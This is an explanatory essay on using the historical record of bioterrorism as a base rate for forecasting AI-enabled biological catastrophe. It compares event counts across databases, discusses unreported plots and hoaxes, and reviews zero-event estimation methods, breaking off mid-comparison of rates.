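# The historical record of bioterrorism as a base rate for forecasts of AI-enabled biological catastrophe

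## What is a base rate, and what does the record of biological attacks contain?

Bioterrorism is the use or threatened use of biological agents by people who pursue a political, religious or other ideological cause and do not act for a state. The agents are disease-causing microorganisms, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Terrorists have used biological agents far less often than guns and bombs, and no known terrorist has killed a thousand people with them.

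*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes a split between experts who think future AI systems could allow more terrorists to make biological weapons and experts who consider this speculative. Counting AI-enabled epidemics can't settle the disagreement because none has happened, so forecasters tend to start from the record of attacks carried out without AI and adjust from there. But the number of biological "events" or "cases" in that record is 28, 33, 38, 123 or 180, depending on the source, and each figure is correct under its source's rules for what to count.

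### Base rates and related terms

Suppose a woman who has never repaired an appliance plans to fix her washing machine, and a friend wants to estimate how likely she is to succeed. The friend knows that of 100 people who tried this for the first time, 30 succeeded. That 30 percent is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, used as a starting point for a forecast. The 100 people are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The friend could instead have used first-time repairers of any appliance, or only those who owned the right tools. These groups would give other percentages, and the friend cannot decide which group to use by arithmetic alone.

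The 30 percent is also the friend's prior, which is his probability before he considers a new piece of evidence. If he then hears that she trained as an electrician, he should raise his estimate above 30 percent.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with existing tools such as internet search. Suppose 30 in 100 people can complete a repair with a search engine and repair videos, and 45 in 100 can complete it with an AI system. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Comparing the 45 with people who had no help at all would exaggerate what the AI system added. Righetti explains that when AI companies test their models for biological misuse, they try to check whether a model helps people with virology tasks more than the internet already does. The historical base rate of biological attacks includes almost no uplift from AI, because nearly all the attackers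 worked before such systems existed.

The friend has a clearer outcome to count than anyone who forecasts bioterrorism, because the machine either runs on Saturday evening or does not.

### What counts as an event

A forecast about "bioterrorism" might concern any of several outcomes, which differ greatly in how often they happen and how many people they hurt. An attempt is a real effort to obtain or use a biological weapon, whether or not it succeeds. An acquisition means that somebody obtained an agent. The more severe outcomes are an attack that injures or kills anyone, an attack that kills 1,000 people, and an epidemic that kills 10,000 or 100,000. Most attempts never lead to an acquisition, and most recorded attacks hurt few people or none. To get a rate for epidemics from a rate for attempts, a forecaster therefore also has to estimate how many attempts get through each stage in between.

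The University of Maryland keeps a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events that separates some of these stages. According to a War on the Rocks account of the data up to 2013, the database groups plots with failed efforts to acquire an agent, and puts possession without use at a separate level. It counts any use as an attack, on the presumption that the attacker completed the earlier stages. Of 88 events in the United States, 47 were attacks, six were cases of possession, and 35 were plots or failed acquisitions. A writer could correctly cite either 88 events or 47 attacks from the same data, but neither number measures how many people were harmed.

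The word "success" can also mislead. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), an overview of the Maryland data, gives a success percentage for each type of ideology, calculated as the number of attacks or attempted attacks divided by the number of events. Anti-abortion extremists score 100 percent, with 22 attacks in 22 events. An attack that hurt nobody still counts as a success. Of the 284 attacks of all types in the database, most of them chemical, only 65 are known to have killed anyone through the agent itself.

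In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about whether to count only confirmed, successful uses of a biological weapon, to include attempts and suspected uses, or to include even cases in which an attacker would have used such a weapon if he could have obtained one. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question they were forecasting, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions about biological weapons. This choice is easy to defend, since a question about 1,000 deaths is best compared with events that caused 1,000 deaths. But it excludes every failed attempt, which is the only direct evidence of how many people try to carry out such attacks.

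Accidents need to be treated separately because terrorism databases leave them out, while some forecasts cover all human-caused epidemics, whether they start from a deliberate or an accidental release. Including accidents could make a very large difference, because the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, at least one human-caused epidemic has killed far more than 100,000 people, although no deliberate attack has done so.

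### Contagious and non-contagious agents

Only some pathogens spread from person to person. Anthrax in practice does not, so an anthrax attack can kill only people whom the attacker exposes, and a larger death toll requires a larger attack. With a contagious agent, even a small attack can cause great harm, because the first people infected can infect others. How much harm follows depends on how the disease spreads and how well health authorities respond.

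Attacks with contagious and non-contagious agents therefore belong in different reference classes. A few dozen small attacks with non-contagious agents are decent evidence that exposing large numbers of people is hard, but poor evidence about the chance that a contagious agent, once released, would start an epidemic, because none of them used one. The choice of agent also changes the attackers' incentives. *Going Viral* (2022), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, points out that a group using a contagious agent risks killing its own supporters. The article also distinguishes contagious from non-contagious agents and finds no evidence of any successful mass-casualty terrorist attack with a contagious one.

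Toxins are even further from causing an epidemic, because they cannot reproduce. Yet the databases generally classify them as biological. Binder reports that 51 percent of the biological events in the Maryland data, the best-known database of non-state biological weapons, involved the use or planned use of a toxin. Those events could not have caused an epidemic even if the plans had succeeded. Binder also reports that no biological attack or attempted attack with anything other than a toxin has occurred since 2011. Righetti estimates the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, and leaves anthrax attacks and misuse by states to separate analyses. That separation seems right, though it excludes most of the historical cases.

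### Three counts of the same history

The Global Terrorism Database lists terrorist attacks of all kinds since 1970. In *Bioterrorism*, Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) searched it for every terrorist use of a biological weapon from 1970 through 2019. They found 33 attacks, or 0.02 percent of all those in the database, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. Twenty-one took place in the United States and three in Kenya; no other country had more than two. The search covered only attacks in which a weapon was used, so it leaves out plots that the police broke up early.

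The Combating Terrorism Center counted 38 biological events in the same database over the same years, so even this simple exercise does not give a stable number. The difference is trivial as a share of the more than 200,000 terrorist events of all kinds, since both counts round to 0.02 percent. But it changes the rate of biological attacks by 15 percent, even before accounting for disagreements about definitions.

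In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a much older and broader survey, Carus (1998) tried to find every case in open sources in which someone used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. The February 2001 revision covers the whole twentieth century. Carus originally hoped to study terrorists, but found so few confirmed cases that he added criminals with private motives, such as revenge or money, and covert use by governments. His definition of bioterrorism includes threats and does not require that the perpetrator meant to intimidate a government, since some groups only wanted to kill as many people as they could.

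Carus researched 269 alleged cases and could confirm 180 that did not involve states. Of these, 137 were threats or hoaxes, and another ten involved interest in an agent but no possession. Perpetrators acquired an agent in the remaining 33 cases. They did not use it in 12 of those, and used it or tried to in 21. Sixteen of the 21 were criminal cases and five were terrorist cases. Carus found verified human illness in only one of the five. Depending on the question, a base rate drawn from this study could therefore count 180 cases of any kind, including threats, 33 of acquisition, 21 of use or attempted use, five of use or attempted use by terrorists, or one of terrorist use that made people ill.

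The choice of period changes the rate just as much. Of the 180 confirmed cases, 153 date from the 1990s. The average is fewer than two cases a year over the whole century, but about 15 a year for the 1990s alone. Carus saw an explosion of interest in biological agents among criminals. But hoaxes make up so much of the total that the increase is weak evidence of how many people were trying to obtain a real weapon.

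The Maryland database falls between these two in what it admits. It begins in 1990, and START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, the website on which the university's terrorism research centre publishes it, presents it as the continuation of an earlier collection called POICN. Binder and Ackerman (2021), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced that collection with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, set out the rules for inclusion:

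- The event must be intentional.
- It must involve violence against people or property, or a plan or threat of violence.
- The perpetrator must operate independently of any state, although a state may have supplied materials or training.

The database leaves out purely criminal events. It classifies an event by the agent the perpetrators intended to use, even if they ended up with something else, so a biological "event" may have involved no biological agent.

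Under these rules, Tin, Cheng and colleagues counted 565 events from 1990 to 2020. The 123 biological events among them caused 19 deaths and 59 injuries. Binder extends the count to 593 events through 2024, of which about 132 (22.3 percent) involved biological agents. The database includes 284 attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those were biological. About one in five biological events was therefore an attack or attempted attack. Chemical weapons are the main reason the share for all events is higher, at nearly half.

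Because the database excludes crimes, it omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012, which Binder notes were plainly criminal. His team has begun a separate criminal database, which so far holds 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Nine of them were biological attacks, all involving toxins. Motive hardly matters when estimating how many people can get hold of a biological agent and use it, so excluding criminal cases lowers that rate for no good reason. The exclusion makes more sense when estimating how many people want to kill strangers in large numbers.

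All of these collections rely on public sources, so they also miss some incidents altogether.

### The cases behind the totals

The search of the Global Terrorism Database found 806 injuries, while the search of the Maryland data covered far more events but found 59. A single poisoning explains nearly all of the difference.

In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult, which had a large commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles with salmonella to keep residents from voting in a coming election. Carus reports that an estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 of them were hospitalized, but nobody died. The Maryland database doesn't include the attack because it starts six years later. Subtracting the 751 from the 806 injuries leaves 55 for the other 32 attacks. Excluding this one attack therefore lowers the average from 24 injuries per attack to fewer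 than two, so the average is not much use for forecasting.

Deaths show a similar pattern. In the autumn of 2001, someone sent letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to highly secure laboratories, was solely responsible, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026). These five deaths are more than half of the nine deaths from biological attacks that Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone found in half a century of terrorism.

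The letters also show how hard it is to decide what counts as one event. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone attribute most of the reported attacks to a single suspected perpetrator in the United States, which suggests that the Global Terrorism Database counts the letters as several attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), an article on the value of spending to prevent biological disasters, uses a list that counts them as one. That list has 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters caused any deaths. It also has 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death in total. Each series averages about one incident a year, and the article assumes one incident a year with at most tens of deaths. Other estimates it cites range tenfold, from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year, even though small attacks are supposed to be well documented.

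The death tolls in these two cases also don't show how many people the attackers could have killed had they wanted to kill as many as possible. The Rajneeshees wanted people to be ill on election day, and the Combating Terrorism Center thinks the sender of the anthrax letters wanted, at least in part, to spread fear and disruption. Ivins was a trained specialist with access to a government laboratory, and Binder concludes that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely uncommon and confined to criminal activity involving insiders. The letters are therefore some evidence of what such specialists can do, but very little evidence of what the untrained people at the center of most worries about AI could do.

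There is even less evidence about groups that did want mass death. Carus names two that clearly had this aim. One was R.I.S.E., a small American group of the 1970s that hoped to kill most of humanity so that the species could start again. It is not among the five terrorist groups that Carus confirms used or tried to use an agent. The other was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried to spread biological agents in the early 1990s, although Carus found no evidence that it ever produced any. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people with nerve gas, so it counts as a chemical attack.

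The other three of Carus's five terrorist cases show how loosely the term "use" can apply. A group called Dark Harvest protested by dumping soil at a defence research site. The soil came from a Scottish island where the British military had tested anthrax, and was in a form very unlikely to hurt anyone. In Kenya, British officials believed that people linked to the Mau Mau independence movement had poisoned livestock with a plant toxin. Polish resistance organisations reportedly used biological agents against German forces in the Second World War, and one Polish official made the unconfirmed claim that 200 Germans had died. If true, this would be by far the deadliest non-state biological attack on record, though the death toll would still be well below 1,000.

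Only a state has gone past that mark. Japan used biological weapons against China during the Second World War, and Williams counts this as the one instance in the twentieth century in which a state killed more than 1,000 people with such weapons. Frischknecht, in *The History of Biological Warfare*, estimates that biological and toxin warfare killed several tens of thousands of people that century, mostly in the Japanese attacks. The case shows that biological weapons can kill on a large scale, but it makes little sense to include it in a reference class for lone individuals or small groups, because it was the work of an army with a government's resources, fighting a war of invasion.

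Some of the tournament's forecasters went further back, to the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples in America and Australia and to the siege of Caffa in 1346. According to an old suggestion, the siege brought the plague to Europe and so set off the Black Death, which would make it an act of biological warfare with many millions of victims. This is unlikely according to several historical sources cited by Williams. A forecaster who accepted the suggestion would raise the count of state attacks with more than 100,000 deaths from zero to one, but the count for non-state attackers would stay the same.

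The table below covers only deliberate acts. Its rows come from sources with different dates and rules, so dividing one row by another would not give a valid success rate.

| Outcome | Non-state actors | States | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any biological event, from plot to attack | About 132 | Excluded | 1990–2024, Binder |
| Confirmed acquisition, with or without use | 33, of which 8 by terrorists | Counted separately | 1900–2000, Carus |
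| Attack or attempted attack | 28 | Excluded | 1990–2024, Binder |
| Terrorist incident with any deaths | 1 | Excluded | 1972–2014, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* |
| Attack killing 1,000 or more | 0 | 1 (Japan in China) | Twentieth century for states, all known cases for non-state actors, Williams |
| Attack killing 10,000 or more | 0 | 1, if all the Japanese attacks count as one event | Twentieth century for states, Frischknecht |
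| Attack killing 100,000 or more | 0 | 0 | All known cases, leaving out the disputed siege of Caffa, Williams |

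## How many attempts, foiled plots and hoaxes does the record miss or miscount?

A biological plot or attack enters a database only if somebody notices it, recognises it as deliberate and makes it public, and if it meets the database's rules. Real incidents can fail any of these conditions. Databases can also wrongly include hoaxes, boasts and badly sourced reports.

### How an incident gets in or drops out

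According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), software filters more than a million media articles a day, on all subjects, and researchers read between 8,000 and 16,000 a month to identify attacks for the database. An attack qualifies only if at least one independent and reliable source documents it and the attackers were "out the door", meaning on their way to carry it out. Planning, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies do not qualify.

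The out-the-door rule excludes most of the history of biological weapons, because anyone who wants such a weapon must first obtain the agent, and most efforts end at that stage. The Maryland CBRN database includes plots and failed acquisitions, but only those that became public. Binder says his team used no restricted government material and interviewed nobody involved in investigating the events, so the database has no entry for a plot that an intelligence service stopped and kept classified.

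Some attacks go unrecognised even when people fall ill. Health officials at first blamed the 1984 salmonella outbreak in The Dalles on restaurant workers' poor hygiene. Investigators established that it was deliberate only about a year later, when the cult responsible was falling apart. An attack that gave only five people a common infection could easily be mistaken for a natural outbreak, and a release that hurt nobody might leave no trace. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks became known only after the police had raided the cult over its use of nerve gas.

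Police stop other plots early. Dahl's *The Plots that Failed* (2011) examined 176 failed plots of all kinds against American targets over 25 years and concluded that conventional law enforcement, rather than imaginative intelligence analysis, had foiled most of them. Righetti points out that American state and local forces have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes to the FBI when they deal with the crimes themselves. The forces most likely to foil a plot can therefore leave it unreported.

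The record may also miss plots that were abandoned. Binder counts 32 CBRN plots that the plotters gave up, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. One British couple planned to use ricin, a poison found in castor beans, before switching to a bomb in 2016. Binder thinks it possible that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into CBRN weapons, though nobody has shown this. Detectives investigating a bombing may never learn that the bomber had considered another weapon, and they have little reason to publish it if they do.

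The chance that a case becomes public also depends on where it happens. Maryland keeps a separate database of individuals who used or sought CBRN weapons, and 34.6 percent of them operated in the United States. Binder suspects that this share is high mainly because American courts are open, not because unusually many Americans pursue such weapons. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others between 1990 and 2024.

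Trends over time are also unreliable. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the Global Terrorism Database warns that differences in the number of attacks before and after 1998, 2008 and 2012 may partly reflect changes in how researchers collected the data. The published data end in 2020 because START lost its funding partway through collecting the 2021 data. Cases can also surface years late, and Binder's team searched back to 2000 for ones it had missed. The apparent decline in CBRN events in recent years could therefore shrink as missed cases come to light.

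### Two recent ricin cases

An arrest in India shows how much can remain unclear even after police announce a case. According to *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India* (2025), by the Indian research group SSPC, Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad arrested a doctor at a toll plaza on 8 November 2025 with firearms and nearly 4 kg of castor-bean mash. His phone records led police to two more men. SSPC says initial investigation linked him to an operative of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch, but the Indian newspaper DT Next reported police as saying they were still investigating the link. Police believed he had begun making ricin, but ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reported that they did not yet know how pure it was or what he planned to do with it.

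This case is not an event under the Global Terrorism Database's rules, because nobody was on the way to an attack. Under the Maryland CBRN rules it would be a biological plot, provided the motive was ideological. If the police had found the guns but missed the mash, it would be an ordinary weapons arrest and would not appear on any list of biological cases.

Motive is even harder to judge in an American case. In October 2026, a federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He had previously been convicted for a terrorist plot (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). The new charges concern possession, and the earlier plot does not establish what he wanted the ricin for, so these facts are not enough to classify the new case as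 terrorism.

### Hoaxes and doubtful cases

After the anthrax letters of 2001, people in the United States mailed harmless powders and let the recipients think they were anthrax. Each letter was a possible attack until a laboratory tested it, so a count of suspicious letters would have looked like a wave of bioterrorism, even though, according to the FBI, only one person was sending anthrax.

Databases differ in how they count hoax letters. START's codebook has a category called "Fake Weapons" for weapons that a perpetrator claimed were real but that turned out not to exist or not to work. A hoax letter can therefore count as a terrorist attack without counting as a biological one. START excludes threats with no action behind them. Carus included both threats and hoaxes, and they make up most of his 180 confirmed cases, so that total overstates the number of biological attacks.

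The rule for separating incidents can make the inflation much worse. The codebook treats attacks at different times or places as separate incidents, so letters from one sender can count as several. White and Hollingsworth (2026), in *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials*, report that investigators linked more than 700 mailings in the autumn of 2026 to the same sender. The powders tested so far were yeast or flour. If the charges are right, one man's mailings would count as a single incident by perpetrator, but by letter they would count as nearly four times as many incidents as Carus confirmed for the whole twentieth century.

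Real but trivial or badly documented cases cause a similar problem. A group may boast of a weapon it does not have, and a government may accuse its enemies of seeking one. START complains that earlier datasets generally included events with little checking that they had happened. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) describes how START grades each event in its own CBRN data by its sources. An event with a single source gets the lowest grade. The highest grade requires three independent sources, or two with competing biases, and only just over half of the events received it. The collection even included "proto-plots", for which the sources gave no evidence of an actual plot but mentioned possible groundwork for one, such as the discovery of a chemical weapons manual.

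The total has also fallen. Breiger and colleagues reported 534 cases for 1990 to 2015, but Binder and Ackerman later reported 517 for a period two years longer. START presumably removed or merged some of the weaker cases.

A forecaster could keep only the highest-graded cases and discard nearly half of the data. That would remove many false reports, but also real plots that only one newspaper covered. Failed efforts by obscure individuals are especially likely to have a single source, so a strict filter makes the undercount of failures worse.

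### The ricin calculation

The effect of under-reporting follows from a simple relation:

observed incidents = true incidents × chance of being recorded

The true number of incidents is roughly the number recorded divided by the chance that an incident is recorded. If a list includes one incident in four and contains ten, there were about 40.

Righetti applies this kind of reasoning to ricin in the United States. A Wikipedia list has about eight incidents this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true rate was above ten a year. Ten a year would make 250 incidents over 25 years, and if only eight of them became public, the chance of being recorded was about 3 percent.

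The figure of ten a year is an opinion that experts gave in interviews. Righetti does not say what they based it on, and nobody has published a count that would confirm it. The figure is also an "intention rate", so it may include people who wanted ricin but did little about it. Part of the thirtyfold gap could therefore come from comparing intentions with incidents rather than from under-reporting.

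The count of eight is too low even for public cases. About 29 of the 71 events in Binder's separate criminal database were biological, and 69 percent of those involved ricin, which makes about 20 ricin cases worldwide. If the American share is the same as for the whole database, 62 percent, about 12 of the 20 happened in the United States. That is more than one a year over the decade the database mainly covers, or about four times the rate from the Wikipedia list, even though it excludes secret cases and any that Binder classes as ideological. At that rate, the experts' figure implies that roughly one case in eight becomes public. This is more plausible than one in thirty but still uncertain, because the experts' figure is a guess and the count of public cases is incomplete.

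### What hidden attempts do to the success rate

Counting hidden attempts would raise the attempt rate, but the effect on the success rate depends on which attempts are hidden. Using the Maryland data, Righetti counts 130 efforts by terrorists to get a biological weapon, of which 26, or 20 percent, succeeded. If the database included every success but only one failure in ten, the 104 recorded failures would represent 1,040 real ones, and the success rate would be 26 in 1,066, or 2.4 percent. If it missed the same share of successes and failures, the rate would still be 20 percent.

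The record probably misses failures more often than successes. Righetti warns that such databases tend to favour successes, which are easier to observe. This bias makes the 20 percent figure too high as a guide to future attackers. But he also notes that many of the recorded plotters sought closely watched substances, and that general biological equipment may be easier to buy, which makes the figure too low. He keeps it as a rough estimate.

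Missing or miscounted attempts do not change the number of known mass-casualty attacks. An attack that killed a thousand people would almost certainly be recorded, with the possible exception of an epidemic that passed for natural. The unresolved origin of COVID-19 shows that investigators can remain unsure how even an enormous outbreak began. The record contains no biological attack by a non-state actor that killed 1,000 people, whether there were eight attempts or 250. But the number of attempts affects how strongly that absence suggests such attacks are difficult. Eight failures could be due to bad luck or half-hearted effort, while 250 would suggest that the task is very hard for the kind of people who try it.

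A forecaster who corrects the number of attempts has to correct the success rate as well. Multiplying the high attempt rate from the interviews, ten a year, by the 20 percent success rate from the database would give two successes a year, while the public rate of 0.3 attempts a year gives one success in about 16 years. But if there really are ten attempts a year, and nearly all of the hidden ones failed, then 20 percent is far too high for the whole group.

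### Why hidden failures matter for AI

Hidden attempts are nearly irrelevant to the historical rate of successful attacks, but they could matter a great deal to a forecast of what AI would change, even if the two corrections cancel out.

In two imaginary countries, somebody succeeds in making a usable biological weapon once every ten years. Many people try in the first country and nearly all fail, while hardly anybody tries in the second but those who do are fairly capable. An AI system then raises the chance of success by ten percentage points for everyone who tries.

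| | Many hidden failures | Few attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | one every three years |
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 30% |
| Successes per year without AI | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success with AI | 11% | 40% |
| Successes per year with AI | 1.1 | about 0.13 |

The two countries had identical records of success, but successes rise elevenfold in the first and by a third in the second. Many hidden failures would mean that there are people whom better tools could help. Few attempts would suggest that few people want to carry out an attack, and better tools would not help those who don't.

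Whether real hidden failures would respond like this depends on why they failed. AI advice on laboratory work would do little for somebody who lost interest or was caught through an informer. But Binder's finding that CBRN plotters generally lack significant chemical or biological skills suggests that at least some of them could use the help. The 12 abandoned plots that turned conventional also suggest this, since those plotters still wanted to attack and had given up only on the weapon. Research that Righetti cites found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act. That would leave plenty of time to use a better tool, although the figure covers only people who were eventually caught, and it is unclear how much they did in the meantime.

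The ricin figures don't transfer directly to epidemics, because ricin cannot spread from person to person and somebody who wants to poison an enemy may not want to start an outbreak. For people with science degrees who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, Righetti works from about two cases in 30 years. He allows that there may be undocumented cases, but also that engineering a virus is a very specific thing to attempt, and he makes a judgment call that these considerations roughly cancel. If the thirtyfold ricin gap applied here too, the two cases would become 60. There is no particular reason to think it does, but no data rule out a smaller correction, say threefold or fivefold.

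A low number of attempts would not be entirely reassuring either, because intent may depend on difficulty. Righetti observes that a person who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. Some people may never have tried because they correctly expected to fail, and they are rightly missing from every database because they did nothing. In the second country of the example, an AI system that made success more likely could also increase the number of attempts, in which case the estimated increase from 0.1 to 0.13 would be too low.

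## How can a rate be calculated from events that have never happened?

No biological attack by a non-state actor has killed at least 1,000 people in the last 50 years, so dividing events by years gives a rate of zero. This is a poor forecast because it implies that such an attack cannot happen, even though zero fits the data better than any other number. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that an observed frequency of zero indicates a low probability without implying a probability of zero.

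A forecaster can get a more useful number in two main ways. One is to add an assumption, made before looking at the record, about which rates are plausible. The other is to study the smaller attacks that did happen and extend the pattern to larger ones.

### The Poisson model

The Poisson model describes events that happen at random moments but at a steady average rate. It assumes that the rate is the same every year, and that one event makes another neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ events a year, then

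chance of no event in T years = e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one would expect half an event in 50 years, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. A quiet half-century is therefore the likeliest result even if the danger is real. At 10 percent a year, the chance of seeing none falls below 1 percent.

Neither assumption is quite true of terrorism. Attackers copy each other, governments tighten security after an attack, and the rate can change with the number of people who have the necessary skills. But the model is simple enough to show exactly how much a run of years without an event should lower the estimated rate.

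### Estimates from 50 quiet years

The best-known correction for a count of zero is Laplace's rule of succession. If all n instances so far have had some characteristic, the next will have it with probability (n+1)/(n+2) (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). After 50 years without an attack, the rule gives a 51/52 chance that the next year will also have none, and a 1/52 chance, or about 1.9 percent, that it will have one.

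The rule works as if the forecaster had seen one extra year with an attack and one extra year without. This follows from its assumption that, before looking at any history, every yearly probability between 0 and 100 percent is equally plausible. That assumption implies that a forecaster who hasn't yet looked at the record should think a mass-casualty biological attack is as likely as not in any given year, which few people believe.

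The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to low rates. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the answer would not depend on how one expresses the unknown quantity, for example as a yearly rate or as an average waiting time. In the Poisson model it adds half an imaginary event instead of a whole one, so the estimate is 0.5/50, or 1 percent a year. The assumption is again made for mathematical convenience and is not based on evidence about biology or terrorists.

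*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons remember the "rule of three" when they read about operations with no complications. If an event has not occurred in n observations, and n is above 30, the upper 95 percent limit on its risk is 3/n. For 50 years without an attack, that limit is 6 percent a year. At that rate, one would expect three attacks in 50 years, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing none would be smaller.

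So 6 percent is roughly the highest rate still compatible with the record, not a best guess, though people sometimes quote it as one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, calls it a worst case and proposes 2/(5n) as an estimate of the risk itself, chosen to minimize the largest expected error. That formula gives 0.8 percent a year here.

| Estimate of the yearly rate | 25 quiet years | 50 quiet years | 100 quiet years |
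|---|---|---|---|
| Plain frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quigley and colleagues | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Laplace's rule | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 12% | 6% | 3% |

### Choosing the window and the unit

Doubling the window roughly halves every figure above zero. A forecaster can therefore get almost any answer between 0.4 and 4 percent by choosing among common formulas and varying the starting date.

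Some starting dates are easier to defend than others. The Global Terrorism Database begins in 1970, which makes about 50 years a natural choice, and Carus searched the whole twentieth century, which would justify 100. But a year without an attack is evidence only if somebody could have carried one out that year. Including the Middle Ages would push the estimate close to zero, which would be silly because nobody then knew what a microorganism was. Restricting the window to the last 25 years, on the grounds that earlier biology was too primitive, doubles the 50-year estimate. No attack of this kind has happened in those 25 years either, so the estimate rises only because the forecaster has discarded the evidence from earlier years.

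The result of Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. They disagree because the first assumes that all probabilities are equally plausible for a quiet decade, while the second assumes this for a quiet year.

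Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to divide time ever more finely, which leads to a formula for the chance of no event in the next t years after T quiet ones:

1 / (1 + t/T)

After 50 years without an attack, the estimated chance of one is 2.0 percent in the next year and 16.7 percent in the next decade. A prior that favours no timescale was also tried, but with no past events it gave zero risk forever, so an imaginary event was added back. The estimates therefore combine the 50 years on record with one assumed event, and without that event the risk would be zero.

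Long forecasts also depend on whether the estimated rate falls as years pass without an event. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, treats every past day as a trial under Laplace's rule and applies the resulting daily probability to every day in the forecast period. For the coming year this also gives 2.0 percent. For the coming 50 years it gives 63 percent, while Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 50 percent. RAND's figure is higher because its daily rate stays fixed however many quiet years go by. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* objects to fixed rates because somebody who is unsure of the yearly risk of nuclear war should lower their estimate if 50 more years pass without one. The objection hardly affects a one-year forecast of bioterrorism, but it matters for forecasts that run to the end of the century.

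The unit could also be attacks instead of years. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone found 33 biological attacks in 50 years, none of which killed 1,000 people. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 35 chance that the next attack will kill that many. At 33 attacks per 50 years, that is 1.9 percent a year, the same as before. The two estimates differ only if attacks become more or less frequent. If the number of attacks doubled, the estimate per attack would imply nearly twice the yearly risk, while the estimate per year would not rise until an attack killed that many people.

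### Using what is already known

None of these priors is neutral. Winkler and colleagues show that the usual "noninformative" priors give very different answers when the count is zero, though the choice among them does little harm in most problems with plenty of data. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution for zero counts in classical statistics and concluded that a prior is necessary. If a forecaster has to use a prior anyway, it makes sense to choose a believable one.

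Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, which doctors have given to 167 patients with no reactions. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk, though there was little reason to think the new one was that dangerous. Starting from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, Winkler and colleagues estimate the new agent's risk at 0.022 percent, with an upper limit of 0.11 percent.

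Forecasters of bioterrorism have no comparable earlier case to base a prior on, and people disagree about what the prior should be. They still have a strong reason to want one, because Laplace's rule uses only the number of events and the number of years. No non-state biological attack has killed 1,000 people, so the count is also zero for 100,000 deaths and for a billion. The rule therefore gives 1.9 percent a year for all three. This can't be right, since an attack that kills a billion people must be less likely than one that kills at least 1,000.

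Choosing the highest defensible figure out of caution can make a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues took up the problem after co-author Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8 percent when they used the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate, and at 5.3 percent when they used their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, one extra percentage point of yearly risk from AI looks small beside a base rate of 6 percent but large beside one of 0.1 percent, so someone who inflated the base rate to be careful could end up dismissing the effect of AI as minor.

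### How much 50 quiet years can show

The Poisson formula also shows how well the record can distinguish between proposed rates. A study of expert forecasts gave rates of 0.3 percent a year without certain advances in AI and 1.5 percent with them. The probability of 50 years without an event is e^(−0.15), or 0.86, at a constant rate of 0.3 percent a year, and e^(−0.75), or 0.47, at 1.5 percent.

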